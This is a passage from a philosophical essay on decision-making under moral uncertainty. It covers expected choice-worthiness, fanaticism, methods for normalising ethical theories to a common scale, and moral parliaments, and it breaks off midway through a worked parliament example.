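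MacAskill and Ord also imagine Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat a person, but isn't sure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make a creature a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, what she should eat might depend on which kind she has. MacAskill and Ord find it bizarre that it could then be worth a lot of time and money to find out, even if the answer left her exactly as unsure about whether chickens are persons.

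Weatherson might accept that Sophie should find out, since he already thinks that doubt about whether cows have souls matters in a way that doubt about the importance of their suffering doesn't. The example is a stronger objection to people who agree that moral doubt should affect decisions but want a different rule for it. They have to explain why the source of Sophie's doubt should matter so much.

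MacAskill and Ord's main claim is that the same rule should apply to factual and moral uncertainty, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected utility. They say that if people should be more cautious about factual risks than maximising expected utility implies, as the philosopher Lara Buchak argues, then people should be equally cautious about moral ones.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, point out three ways the two kinds of uncertainty seem to differ. They think these differences make the analogy less secure but don't refute the rule.

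The most important difference is that the outcomes of a factual gamble usually share a scale, such as dollars. But some ethical theories only permit or forbid acts, while others only rank outcomes as better or worse, and it is hard to see what scale they could share. MacAskill and Ord reply that some comparisons are easy, for example when two theories differ about only one obligation. This shows that the rule sometimes applies, but not that it applies to Ruth, whose two theories have very little in common.

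Kaczmarek and colleagues also think that a rule for moral uncertainty should select a good compromise between theories, whereas expected utility theory selects a good gamble. They quote MacAskill himself comparing moral uncertainty to finding a compromise between people with competing preferences. One weakness of this comparison is that people have a claim to be treated fairly and theories don't. It can be wrong to ignore someone's preferences even when satisfying them would do little good, but Ruth doesn't wrong utilitarianism by ignoring it. If she cares about fairness between theories, it must be because fairness helps her avoid serious wrongs, and the average already takes those wrongs into account.

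Their remaining point concerns charity. Jane wants to give away her fortune and has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills for distant children is five times as choice-worthy as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If she spends d% of her money on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, her expected choice-worthiness is

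0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This keeps rising as d increases, so she should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide her money 60–40, as some large donors appear to do.

Many people will share this intuition, but it may not reveal a difference between moral and factual doubt. Suppose Jane knew what mattered but was only 60% confident that deworming did more good than soup kitchens, with the same ratios. The same formula would apply, and she would still feel drawn to divide her money. Either her feeling is mistaken in both cases, or expected utility theory is wrong about the factual case too.

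### Acts that are permissible but not the best

Common-sense morality permits people to do less good than they could. In Kaczmarek and Lloyd's *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers, and you can stop it only by putting your legs on the track and losing them. Most people would call this sacrifice supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what morality requires. You are confident they are right, but you have some credence in a more demanding view on which failing to save the five would be seriously wrong.

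If sacrificing your legs scores at least as high as keeping them under common-sense morality, you have to make the sacrifice, because even a tiny credence in the demanding view breaks a tie. If it scores lower, because you have strong reasons to protect your own body, one option will almost certainly have the higher average and be the only appropriate choice. You would be free to choose only if the averages were exactly equal. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that the rule almost never leaves you a choice, even though you are confident that morality does.

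MacAskill and Ord answer that, on most accounts of supererogation, whether an act is supererogatory depends on something besides its choice-worthiness, such as whether it deserves praise. The rule concerns only choice-worthiness, so leaving out these other features doesn't make it wrong. They add that one could supplement the rule with an account on which several options are appropriate, some more than others, but they don't develop one.

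Kaczmarek and Lloyd think the problem comes from describing the strength of the reasons for an act with a single number. They distinguish how strongly reasons *require* an act from how strongly they *justify* it. An act is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. They borrow an example from Daniel Muñoz, who thinks you have a right over your own body that you can waive. This right justifies keeping your legs without requiring you to keep them. They give keeping your legs a requiring strength of 0.5 and a justifying strength of 10, and saving the strangers 5 for both. You may do either, because each act's justifying strength is greater than the other's requiring strength.

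We can average the two strengths separately across theories. Suppose that on the demanding view, both strengths of keeping your legs are only 0.5, and the other numbers stay the same. If you have 90% credence in common-sense morality, the average justifying strength of keeping your legs is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.05. This is more than 5, so both options are appropriate. If your credence in common-sense morality falls below about 47%, the average falls below 5 and you have to save the strangers. So a rule can give weight to the demanding view without your losing the freedom to choose whenever you have a slight doubt, although it still needs a scale that the theories share.

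The problem also arises with charitable giving. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries who don't donate much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Even those who reject his argument should have some credence in its conclusion, and everyone agrees that donating is permissible, so it seems that anyone with the slightest doubt that keeping the money is permissible should donate.

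MacAskill and Ord think this conclusion is drawn too quickly. Someone who rejects Singer's view should also have some credence that she has most reason to spend the money on herself or her family, in which case donating would be slightly wrong. So they estimate how much is at stake on each side. Saving a child's life cost about $3,400 when they wrote. According to common sense, people must spend that much to save a drowning child, and MacAskill and Ord think this holds even if the money would give the child only a one-in-ten chance. So donating matters at least ten times as much if Singer is right as keeping the money does if he is wrong, and someone with 10% credence in his view should donate. The intuition is much less certain if the chance is one in a hundred, so someone with a credence below 1% may be able to keep the money. They admit the estimate is rough, but it makes the conclusion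 depend on how plausible Singer's view is, which seems right.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

If stakes can outweigh credence, a theory with enormous stakes can outweigh all the others, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose Ruth could save all eight billion people alive by telling one lie. She is almost certain that she should, but she has a credence of one in a million in a theory on which a lie is as bad as 10¹⁰⁰ deaths. In expectation, lying is then as bad as 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴ deaths, far more than eight billion, so maximizing expected value requires her to let everyone die. She would avoid this only if her credence in the theory were below about one in 10⁹⁰.

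The numbers don't have to be so extreme. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. It can see someone collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores going left at −1 and going right at −2. It has 1% credence in a theory that includes a near-absolute duty to save the person it can see, and that scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The expected choice-worthiness is about −101 for left and −12 for right, so a robot that maximises it goes right, despite its 99% credence in the theory that favours left.

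Szabo and colleagues formally define fanaticism and prove that maximising expected choice-worthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be. They propose replacing the average with the median or with a trimmed average, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores. If the theories are ordered by the score they give an option, the option's median is the score at which the running total of credence reaches half. They prove that choosing the option with the highest median is never fanatical. Under this rule the robot would go left, because 99% of the credence is on the utilitarian scores.

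But the median has the same fault as My Favourite Option. The person in the earlier example has 51% credence that refusing to harm people would be slightly wrong, and 49% that harming them would be gravely wrong. The median score for harming them comes from the theory with 51% credence, which counts it as permissible, so under this rule she should harm them however terrible that is on the other theory. A trimmed average does better in this case, but it still leaves out any grave wrong whose probability is small enough. If it left out the worst 5%, someone with 4% credence that an act was monstrous could disregard that possibility.

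Infinite stakes are worse because they stop the rule from working at all. MacAskill and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth +9.9, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which the lie's choice-worthiness is minus infinity. The average for lying is minus infinity, so it seems he shouldn't lie. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. The average for not lying is then minus infinity too, so he can't compare the two options. Since someone could make up similar theories about any act, the rule would never recommend anything.

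Jacob Ross, who raised the problem in 2006, suggested that it may be a mistake to have any real credence in such theories. MacAskill and Ord think it would be overconfident to rule out absolutism when Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, accepted it. To have zero credence in a theory is to be certain that one will never find evidence for it. Yet if everyone else became an absolutist after long reflection, that would be some evidence for absolutism.

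MacAskill and Ord mainly answer that uncertainty about facts leads to the same problem. No one should be completely certain that there isn't an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. If expected utility theory takes this possibility into account, it implies that everyone should go to church, however small the chance that such a heaven exists. MacAskill and Ord conclude that whatever solves the problem for uncertainty about facts will also solve it for uncertainty about ethics, so the problem doesn't count against treating the two alike.

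Nobody has found a comfortable solution for facts, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead has shown why it is so difficult. Imagine that you can save 1,000 lives for certain. You could instead save ten times as many people with a probability that is lower by one hundredth of its present value, in this case 99%. That seems better. You could then exchange the new option for another that again multiplies the number of lives by ten and reduces the probability by one hundredth of its value. Each exchange seems to be an improvement. But after 1,400 of them, you are more than 99.9999% likely to save nobody. Beckstead argued that any view about such choices must accept one of three unattractive positions:

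- Recklessness: the last option really is better than saving 1,000 people for certain, so it can be right to give up a sure benefit for a minuscule chance of an enormous one.
- Timidity: at least one of the exchanges isn't an improvement, and it wouldn't be one however many more lives it might save, because a slight loss of probability outweighs any gain.
- Intransitivity: every exchange is an improvement, but the last option isn't better than the first.

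Maximising expected value with no upper limit on value is reckless. Many people prefer to set a limit, so that extra lives count for less as total value approaches it. This is a form of timidity, and MacAskill and Ord point out its costs. For example, how much it matters to save someone now could depend on how much good happened in the distant past, because that affects how close the world is to the limit. Rejecting transitivity instead would violate one of the consistency axioms.

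So the comparison with factual uncertainty supports MacAskill and Ord's claim that the same rule should apply to moral and factual uncertainty, but it doesn't show that Ruth should use the average. Fanaticism may also be easier to produce in ethics. If a stranger claims that he can save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, you can ask how he would do it, and the larger the number, the less reason you have to believe him. But someone can make up a moral theory on which lying is as bad as 10¹⁰⁰ deaths, or any larger number, and it is hard to say what evidence would make the theory with the larger number less likely.

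MacAskill and Ord do have a reply that applies only to ethics, because it concerns the scale on which moral theories are compared. An absolutist thinks that a lie is infinitely worse than a death, but this could mean that lies matter infinitely or that deaths matter only infinitesimally. On the second reading, the absolutist and the utilitarian agree about how bad a lie is. Utilitarianism then counts the ten lives as worth 100 lies, so if utilitarianism were true, Doug's lie would produce a net gain equal to avoiding 99 lies. He should therefore lie if his credence in utilitarianism on this scale is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. They admit that the first reading seems more natural, so their reply depends on whether there is any good reason to choose one scale over the other.

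### Theories on which nothing is comparable

A theory can also disrupt the average by implying that many options are incomparable, even if it doesn't imply that anything is enormously important. Suppose Ruth has 99.9% credence that helping an injured stranger is better than walking past, and 0.1% credence in a theory on which no two acts are ever comparable. The average requires a number for each option on each theory, and that theory doesn't provide any. Unless we fill in the missing numbers, Ruth can't say that helping is better overall, even though no theory she believes possible ranks walking past above it.

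Newberry and Ord call this the problem of infectious incomparability and treat it as an acute form of fanaticism, because a single theory with almost no credence can make every decision impossible. Nihilism may be such a theory. If it means that all acts are equally choice-worthy, it adds the same amount to each expected value and doesn't change the ranking of the options. But if it means that no act can be compared with any other, the options' expected values can't be compared either.

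Ignoring any theory that doesn't compare the options would be too extreme a remedy. The trustee choosing between a fresco and a wetland might have 90% credence that the two are incomparable. If she ignored this view and based her choice on the other 10% of her credence, she would be treating the choice as much clearer than she thinks it is.

A better approach is to replace the missing number with a range. Perhaps the difference between the fresco and the wetland could reasonably be anything from 20 in favour of one to 20 in favour of the other. If the trustee had 1% credence in this view and 99% in a theory that favoured the wetland by 5, the range would change the average by at most 0.2, and the wetland would still be better overall. If she had 90% credence in this view and 10% in the other theory, the average could favour either option, and the two would be incomparable overall. This works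 as long as the range has limits. When it has none, as in Ruth's case, even 0.1% credence in the view leaves the average without limits too.

### Whether there is an average to maximise

So far we have assumed that Ruth can list the theories she takes seriously. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that the average, expected choice-worthiness, is undefined once we consider what could count as a moral theory. He argues more generally that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must have what he calls "pathological results". He describes his assumptions about how to define a moral theory as reasonable and extremely minimal.

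An average can fail to exist even when every theory assigns finite numbers. Suppose Ruth has credence 1/2 in a theory that assigns a certain lie a choice-worthiness of +2, 1/4 in one that assigns it −4, 1/8 in one that assigns it +8, 1/16 in one that assigns it −16, and so on without end. Her credences add up to 1, but the theories contribute +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on to the average, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles on a value. If almost any way of assigning numbers to acts counts as a moral theory, cases like this one are hard to exclude.

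Ruth could restrict herself to a few theories that people defend. However, MacAskill and Ord criticise Ross for giving some theories no credence, on the grounds that one could still find evidence for them, and the same criticism seems to apply to Ruth. She might answer that she isn't certain the other theories are false, and leaves them out only because nobody could consider every possible theory before answering a patient. Engineers do something similar with uncertainty about facts when they use expected costs to decide how strong a bridge should be, even though one can invent gambles for money that also have no expected value. Côté's more general result doesn't give Ruth a reason to go back to My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option either, since it covers those rules too.

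## Normalising theories to a common scale

Ruth can average across theories only if their numbers share a scale, and a shared scale is hard to find even for theories that look similar. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by welfare per person. Suppose a policy would quadruple a population of eight billion but leave everyone with a welfare of 5 instead of 10. Total utilitarianism requires the policy because total welfare would rise from 80 billion to 160 billion, but average utilitarianism forbids it because average welfare would fall by 5. It isn't obvious whether more is at stake under total or average utilitarianism.

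One could start from a case where average and total utilitarianism agree. In a world with only one person, average and total welfare are equal, so perhaps a unit of one should count as much as a unit of the other. But then a loss of 5 in average welfare is weighed against a gain of 80 billion in total welfare, and someone with 99% credence in average utilitarianism still has to support the policy. One could instead match the theories at a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, where raising the average by 1 raises the total by 10¹⁰⁰. The loss then counts as 5 × 10¹⁰⁰, and even someone with 1% credence in average utilitarianism has to reject the policy.

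Matching them at today's population seems more reasonable. The loss then counts as 40 billion, and we should support the policy if our credence in average utilitarianism is below two-thirds. But if we match them at the 32 billion people who would exist under the policy, the threshold falls to one-third. Neither theory gives us a reason to prefer one of these populations to the other.

Several philosophers have concluded that we can rarely or never compare value across ethical theories. Edward Gracely denied that we can compare the judgements of different theories at all. John Broome thinks that most theories of value have incomparable units, so expected value can rarely help someone who is unsure what is valuable. Brian Hedden argued that average and total utilitarianism are incomparable.

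Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two reasons to doubt that theories can be put on a common scale. Theories may measure different things, as when one is about rights and the other about welfare. But even if they measure the same thing, their units are arbitrary. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the units to national currencies. People can exchange pounds for yen without any overarching currency, but they need an exchange rate, and ethical theories typically don't come with one.

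### Six ways to choose the units

Normalisation sets an exchange rate between theories by multiplying each theory's scores by a positive number. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study rules for choosing this number from the statistical pattern of the scores. In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed that every theory should have the same range, which is the distance between its best and worst options. Andrew Sepielli replied that one could just as well equalise the distance between the best option and the mean. Amartya Sen had made a similar point in 1970 about comparing people's utilities, using the distance between the mean and the worst option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord add three methods of their own.

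Suppose someone has 40% credence in theory T1 and 60% in theory T2, which score four options as follows.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (40%) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 (60%) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both theories have a range of 10, so range normalisation divides all the scores by 10. Option b then has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and d has 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. Options a and c do worse, so b is appropriate.

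Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To equalise variance, we divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation. T1's scores are all 5 away from the mean, so its standard deviation is 5. T2's variance is (25 + 0 + 0 + 25) / 4 = 12.5, so its standard deviation is about 3.54. Option b now gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.41, or about 1.65, and d gets 0.6 × 2.83, or about 1.70, so d is appropriate.

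b is 10 units better than d according to T1 and 5 units worse according to T2. With these credences, b wins if one unit on T2 is worth less than 1⅓ units on T1.

| Method | What it makes equal across theories | Worth of one T2 unit in T1 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Distance from best to worst | 1 | b |
| Max-mean | Distance from best to mean | 1 | b |
| Mean-min | Distance from mean to worst | 1 | b |
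| Mean absolute difference | Average distance between two options | 1⅓ | b or d |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 1.41 | d |
| Deviation from the median | Average distance from the median | 2 | d |

The methods disagree because T2 places two options in the middle, whereas T1 places all four at the extremes. Range ignores the options in the middle. The last three methods count T2 as less spread out, so they stretch its scores.

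### Equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge these methods by a principle of equal say, which they leave vague at first. Theories with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over one's decisions, and someone very confident in any theory should not generally get advice which that theory considers terrible. Matching the scales of average and total utilitarianism at a world of one person violates the principle, because someone almost certain of average utilitarianism would nearly always have to act as a total utilitarian.

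But theories, unlike people, have no claim to fair treatment. One could object that if hardly anything matters much on some theory, we should represent it that way and not inflate its scores. The three authors disagree about whether equal say reveals how theories really compare. But they suggest it could still provide a scale if there is no fact about how the theories compare, or limit the influence of theories with enormous stakes even if there is such a fact. The first use is easier to defend. With the second, someone who believed that a lie really was as bad as a million deaths on one theory, and shrank the number to keep that theory from dominating, would be ignoring part of what she believed.

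The principle that theories should have equal say counts clearly against max-mean and mean-min. Suppose one theory scores four options at 0, 10, 10 and 10, and another scores them at 10, 0, 0 and 0. They are mirror images, so it would be odd to give one more weight than the other. But the best option is 2.5 above the mean on the first theory and 7.5 above it on the second. Max-mean equalises these gaps, so it gives the first theory three times as much weight as the second. Mean-min favours the second theory by the same ratio.

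The main case against equalising ranges involves Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying to him. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. If she equalises the ranges of the two theories over all possible options, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best of these outcomes to the worst is on the utilitarian one. If a happy life counts as +1 and a life of agony as −1, that difference is 20 billion. One per cent of it is 200 million, far more than the value of saving a few relatives, so Sophie must not lie. The same would be true if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

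### Two arguments for variance

Cases like these don't separate the three remaining methods, so MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord try to define equal say precisely. Their first argument makes four assumptions:

- A theory that gives every option the same score has no say.
- A theory's say is the distance between its scores and the nearest set of equal scores.
- There are finitely many options in a choice, and all of them count equally.
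- Distance is Euclidean, which means that one squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

For both T1 and T2, the nearest set of equal scores is 5, 5, 5, 5. T1 differs from it by 5 on all four options, so its distance is √100 = 10. T2 differs by 5 on only two options, so its distance is √50, or about 7.07. These distances are in the same proportion as the standard deviations, and this holds for any scores, so equal say in this sense requires equal variance.

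The conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption. If we add the differences without squaring them, the distances are 20 and 10, and we get deviation from the median. If we count only the largest difference, both distances are 5, and we get range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Euclidean distance is the only one in this family that treats all directions alike, but admit it isn't obviously correct here.

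The second argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election when all the ways others might vote are equally likely. In place of an extra vote, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a tiny increase in someone's credence in a theory, before she knows how the rest of her credence will be divided. They ask how much this would improve her decisions according to that theory, and require the answer to be the same for every theory. In plain terms, their assumptions are:

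- Smoothness: the probabilities of different overall scores vary smoothly, without sudden jumps.
- Boundedness: a tiny change in credence has a limited average effect on the chance of a different decision.
- Symmetry: swapping the labels of the options makes no difference to the probabilities.
- Openness: almost no pattern of overall scores is ruled out in advance.
- Independence: whether one option is available doesn't depend on which others are.
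- Self-consistency: the person uses the same scale to make decisions and to measure how much each theory gains from them.

Suppose A is better than B on some theory. A little extra credence in that theory can change the decision from B to A only if the two were almost tied, and the chance of this is proportional to the difference between A and B on that theory. If the decision changes, the gain is that same difference. So the expected gain is proportional to the square of the difference, and summing these squares over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not the size of the gain, the differences aren't squared and the result is the mean absolute difference.

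MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method both arguments can support and it follows from the versions of those arguments they find most natural. I think including the gain is more convincing, since winning a decision about a million lives matters more to a utilitarian than winning one about a pinprick. But the independence assumption is unrealistic. For example, a nurse who can tell a patient the truth gently can nearly always tell him bluntly too.

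### Normalising one choice or all of them

Each method has a narrow form, which rescales the theories for every choice, and a broad form, which fixes one scale for all choices. Lockhart proposed the narrow form of the range method. Narrow methods are easier to use, because a person only has to consider the options available to her, but they can lead her to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In this example, someone has credence in three theories.

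| | R (40%) | S (30%) | T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options, every narrow method has to treat all the theories alike, for example by giving 1 to the option each theory ranks higher and 0 to the other. The person therefore chooses the option that more of her credence favours. She chooses B over A (with 70% of her credence), C over B (70%) and A over C (60%).

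Narrow methods also can't reflect that a choice matters more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a harmless lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but these methods give both theories the same spread of scores.

Another problem with narrow variance, which Gustafsson mentions, is that what a person should do can depend on whether the list of options contains a duplicate, an option with the same score as another on every theory. In the earlier example, variance favoured d. If we add a second option with d's scores, 0 on T1 and 10 on T2, the standard deviations change to about 4.90 and 3.74. Option b then gets 1.62 and d gets 1.60, so adding a copy of d makes d lose to b.

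Broad methods avoid the circles, because the exchange rate never changes. But there seem to be infinitely many possible options, and on total utilitarianism none is best or worst, so the range and variance may not exist. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore need a measure over all possible options, which determines how much each one counts. They use the person's fundamental prior, the credences she would have about which options she will face before considering any evidence. If they used her current credences, the exchange rate would shift every time she learned something. They average the variance within each set of options she might face, weighted by the prior probability of facing that set.

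Few people could do this calculation even roughly. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not a procedure for making one. Gustafsson objects that what a conscientious person should do now shouldn't depend on her past priors, and he cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the only justification for the measure is that the method needs it.

The measure can also determine what Sophie should do. Suppose the typical spread of scores on her utilitarian theory, the square root of the average variance, is worth ten lives. If every choice she might face has two options and her absolutist theory always forbids one of them, normalising by variance makes the lie as bad as losing 20 lives. At 1% credence that counts as 0.2 lives, so she should lie to save her family. But if the theory forbids an option in only one choice in 10,000 and is indifferent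 in all the others, the lie is as bad as losing 2,000 lives. At 1% credence that counts as 20 lives, so she should tell the truth and let her relatives die. Equal influence arguably requires this, since a theory that rarely forbids anything has all its influence concentrated in a few choices. But normalising by variance therefore doesn't reliably avoid the verdict that made normalising by range look absurd.

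### Plans that every theory ranks lower

Gustafsson, who no longer defends My Favourite Theory, argues that any rule that avoids real comparisons between theories can lead a person to follow a plan that is worse than another available plan according to every theory she thinks possible.

Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2. You are about to read a paper with a new argument for one of them, and you think it is equally likely to support either. Reading it will raise your credence in the theory it supports to 60%. You will then have to choose between a partisan option and a compromise.

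| | Score on T1 | Score on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports T1: partisan option | 5 | 1 |
| Paper supports T1: compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Paper supports T2: partisan option | 1 | 5 |
| Paper supports T2: compromise | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, you take the partisan option in either case, because it is best on the theory you will then find more likely. My Favourite Option and the narrow forms of range and variance give the same result, since with two options they also depend only on which credence is larger.

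If T1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so always taking the partisan option has an expected score under T1 of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the compromise would score 4. The calculation for T2 is the same. So before you read the paper, you can be certain that the plan you are going to follow has a worse expected score than the other one, whichever theory is true. This conclusion doesn't depend on comparing scores across the two columns.

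Strangely, your options depend on which theory the paper supports. Gustafsson gives a longer version in which an independent random event determines your options instead, and the rules still recommend the worse plan, which has an expected score of 5.3 on each theory rather than 6.

You could avoid this problem by adopting the better plan at the start and sticking to it, but then you would have to ignore what you learned from the paper, which doesn't seem conscientious. You could instead normalise over all the plans available at the start, but then your decision would depend on options you can no longer choose.

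Maximising expected choice-worthiness avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate stays the same, even if the rate is arbitrary. If one unit on T1 is worth one on T2, you should compromise in both cases. If one unit on T1 is worth ten on T2, you should take the partisan option when the paper supports T1 and otherwise compromise. That plan scores 4.6 on T1 and 2.8 on T2, which is better on T1 but worse on T2 than compromising in both cases. Gustafsson concludes that averaging may be the best approach despite its arbitrariness. His argument seems strong against My Favourite Theory and the narrow methods. It doesn't apply to broad variance, which also keeps one rate throughout, so against that method he has to rely on his objections to the prior.

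### Taking the scale from the theories themselves

The statistical methods ignore what the theories are about. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Christian Tarsney proposes to start from their content and look for classes of theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison. In the case of Kira's dinner, the three views about welfare agree on how much her own pleasure matters and disagree only about which animals count, so her pleasure gives them a common unit. The view that forbids pork has nothing obvious in common with them. In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), Tarsney also counts the deeper claims that justify or explain a theory's verdicts as part of its content.

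This is the natural approach for closely related theories, but their shared content may not determine a single scale. Average and total utilitarianism agree about a world of one person, but using that agreement to set the scale lets total utilitarianism dominate.

A similar difficulty arises for someone who thinks it equally likely that the suffering of fish matters as much as human suffering or only a hundredth as much. If she sets the importance of human suffering at 1, fish suffering is worth 1 or 0.01, which averages about 0.5, so one human's suffering matters about as much as that of two fish. If she instead sets the importance of fish suffering at 1, human suffering is worth 1 or 100, which averages 50.5, so one human's suffering matters about as much as that of 50 fish.

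Jennifer Carr tried to avoid comparing theories in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020). On her approach, a person divides their credence among moral hypotheses too limited to count as theories, and maximises expected value across them. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that Carr still has to justify comparing value across the hypotheses, though he thinks her method can be put into practice. The fish example supports his objection, because the person in it has no complete ethical theory in mind and still gets two different answers.

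Gustafsson argues that if all theories used a universal scale of moral value, the problem would only shift to how a person should divide her credence. There would be many versions of utilitarianism, identical except that everything matters twice as much, or ten times as much, on one as on another. Arguments for utilitarianism, such as Harsanyi's, don't support any of these versions over the others, so any division of credence among them would be arbitrary.

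Stefan Riedener has adapted Harsanyi's aggregation theorem by replacing people with theories. If a person's overall judgements about her options satisfy the consistency axioms and respect any agreement among her theories, those judgements imply an exchange rate between the theories. Gustafsson objects that many different sets of judgements meet these conditions. Ruth wanted weights to help her reach an overall judgement, but the theorem derives them from overall judgements she has already made.

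### A fixed number of points

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, treats theories like voters who each have the same number of points to distribute among the options. If c is an option's original score on a theory and s is the number of points, the option receives

C = c × s / (sum of the theory's scores for all options)

A theory's points will be spread almost evenly if the choice hardly matters on that theory, and concentrated if it matters greatly. Leicht argues that this respects both equal say and differences in what is at stake.

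In the example with four options, T1's and T2's scores both add up to 20. With 100 points each, b gets 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = 35 and d gets 0.6 × 50 = 30, so b wins. But the zero of an interval scale is arbitrary, so adding 10 to each of T1's scores, to get 20, 20, 10 and 10, doesn't change the theory. T1 now gives b only 33.3 points and d 16.7, so b gets 28.3 overall, d gets 36.7, and d wins.

Leicht suggests giving the worst option zero points when a theory only ranks options. Doing this for every theory would remove the arbitrariness, but it would be equivalent to mean-min normalisation, which treats mirror-image theories differently. It would also rule out giving two options almost equal points when a theory implies that little is at stake between them.

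### How much one would care

Makins bases the common scale on the desires of the person who has to choose. For each theory, this person considers how much she would want an option if the theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Her answer can take into account her self-interest and anything else she cares about. She then averages the strengths of these desires, weighted by her credences in the theories, to get the option's expected desirability. All the numbers measure the same person's desires, so there is only one scale. The method also works for moral codes that contain no numbers. The Ten Commandments give no measure of how bad it is to lie about a friend's singing, but a person can imagine that they are correct and consider how much she would then want to tell the friend the truth.

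Makins applies the ordinary rule to a lottery winner with 40% credence in an impartial theory and 60% in one that gives priority to family. The impartial theory scores a gift to an anti-malaria charity at 1,000 and a gift to relatives at 10. The family theory scores them at 40 and 60. The charity's expected choice-worthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, compared with 40 for the relatives, so the winner should give to the charity. But suppose her desire to give to the charity would have a strength of only 35 if the impartial theory were true, and her other desires match the theories' scores. The charity's expected desirability is then 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 40 = 38, compared with 40 for the relatives, so she should give to her relatives. A theory with enormous stakes therefore can't dominate her decision unless she would care enormously if it were true.

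Richard Bradley argues that we can't meaningfully compare desires across different suppositions. Makins answers that people do this all the time, for example when they say they would like to go to the beach if it were sunny but not if it rained. This seems right, and it makes the proposal more practical than a measure over all possible options.

But the lottery winner gets an easier answer by caring less about morality. Makins accepts this, because he is describing instrumental rationality, which doesn't require people to be conscientious. Edgar could use the method without changing his ways. If his desires would stay the same whichever ethical theory were true, moral uncertainty would make no difference to what he should do. Ruth is in a harder position because she wants to care about each possible wrong as much as it deserves. To know how strongly she should want to avoid the lie if Anna's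 theory were true, she would first have to know how the two theories compare.

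## Moral parliaments

Real parliaments make decisions for people with very different values without first measuring everyone's concerns on a common scale. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested that a person unsure about ethics could imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor and didn't think it was exactly correct. According to Newberry and Ord, he had the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord.

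Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly vote for whatever satisfies her. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most issues in exchange for a concession on one they consider extremely important. She might then donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

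### Voting by lottery

If the majority always wins, though, it has no reason to make concessions. Ruth's parliament has 60 delegates for her view that lying is always wrong and 40 for Anna's utilitarianism. Suppose the parliament has to decide what Ruth should tell the dying patient and whether she should give a £2,000 bonus to her sister or to a malaria charity. The table shows how much each theory gains if its delegates get their way. Each row has its own scale, so we can't compare numbers between rows.

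| | What to tell the patient | Who gets the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is always wrong | Truth: 10 | Sister: 1 |
| Utilitarianism | Lie: 2 | Charity: 10 |

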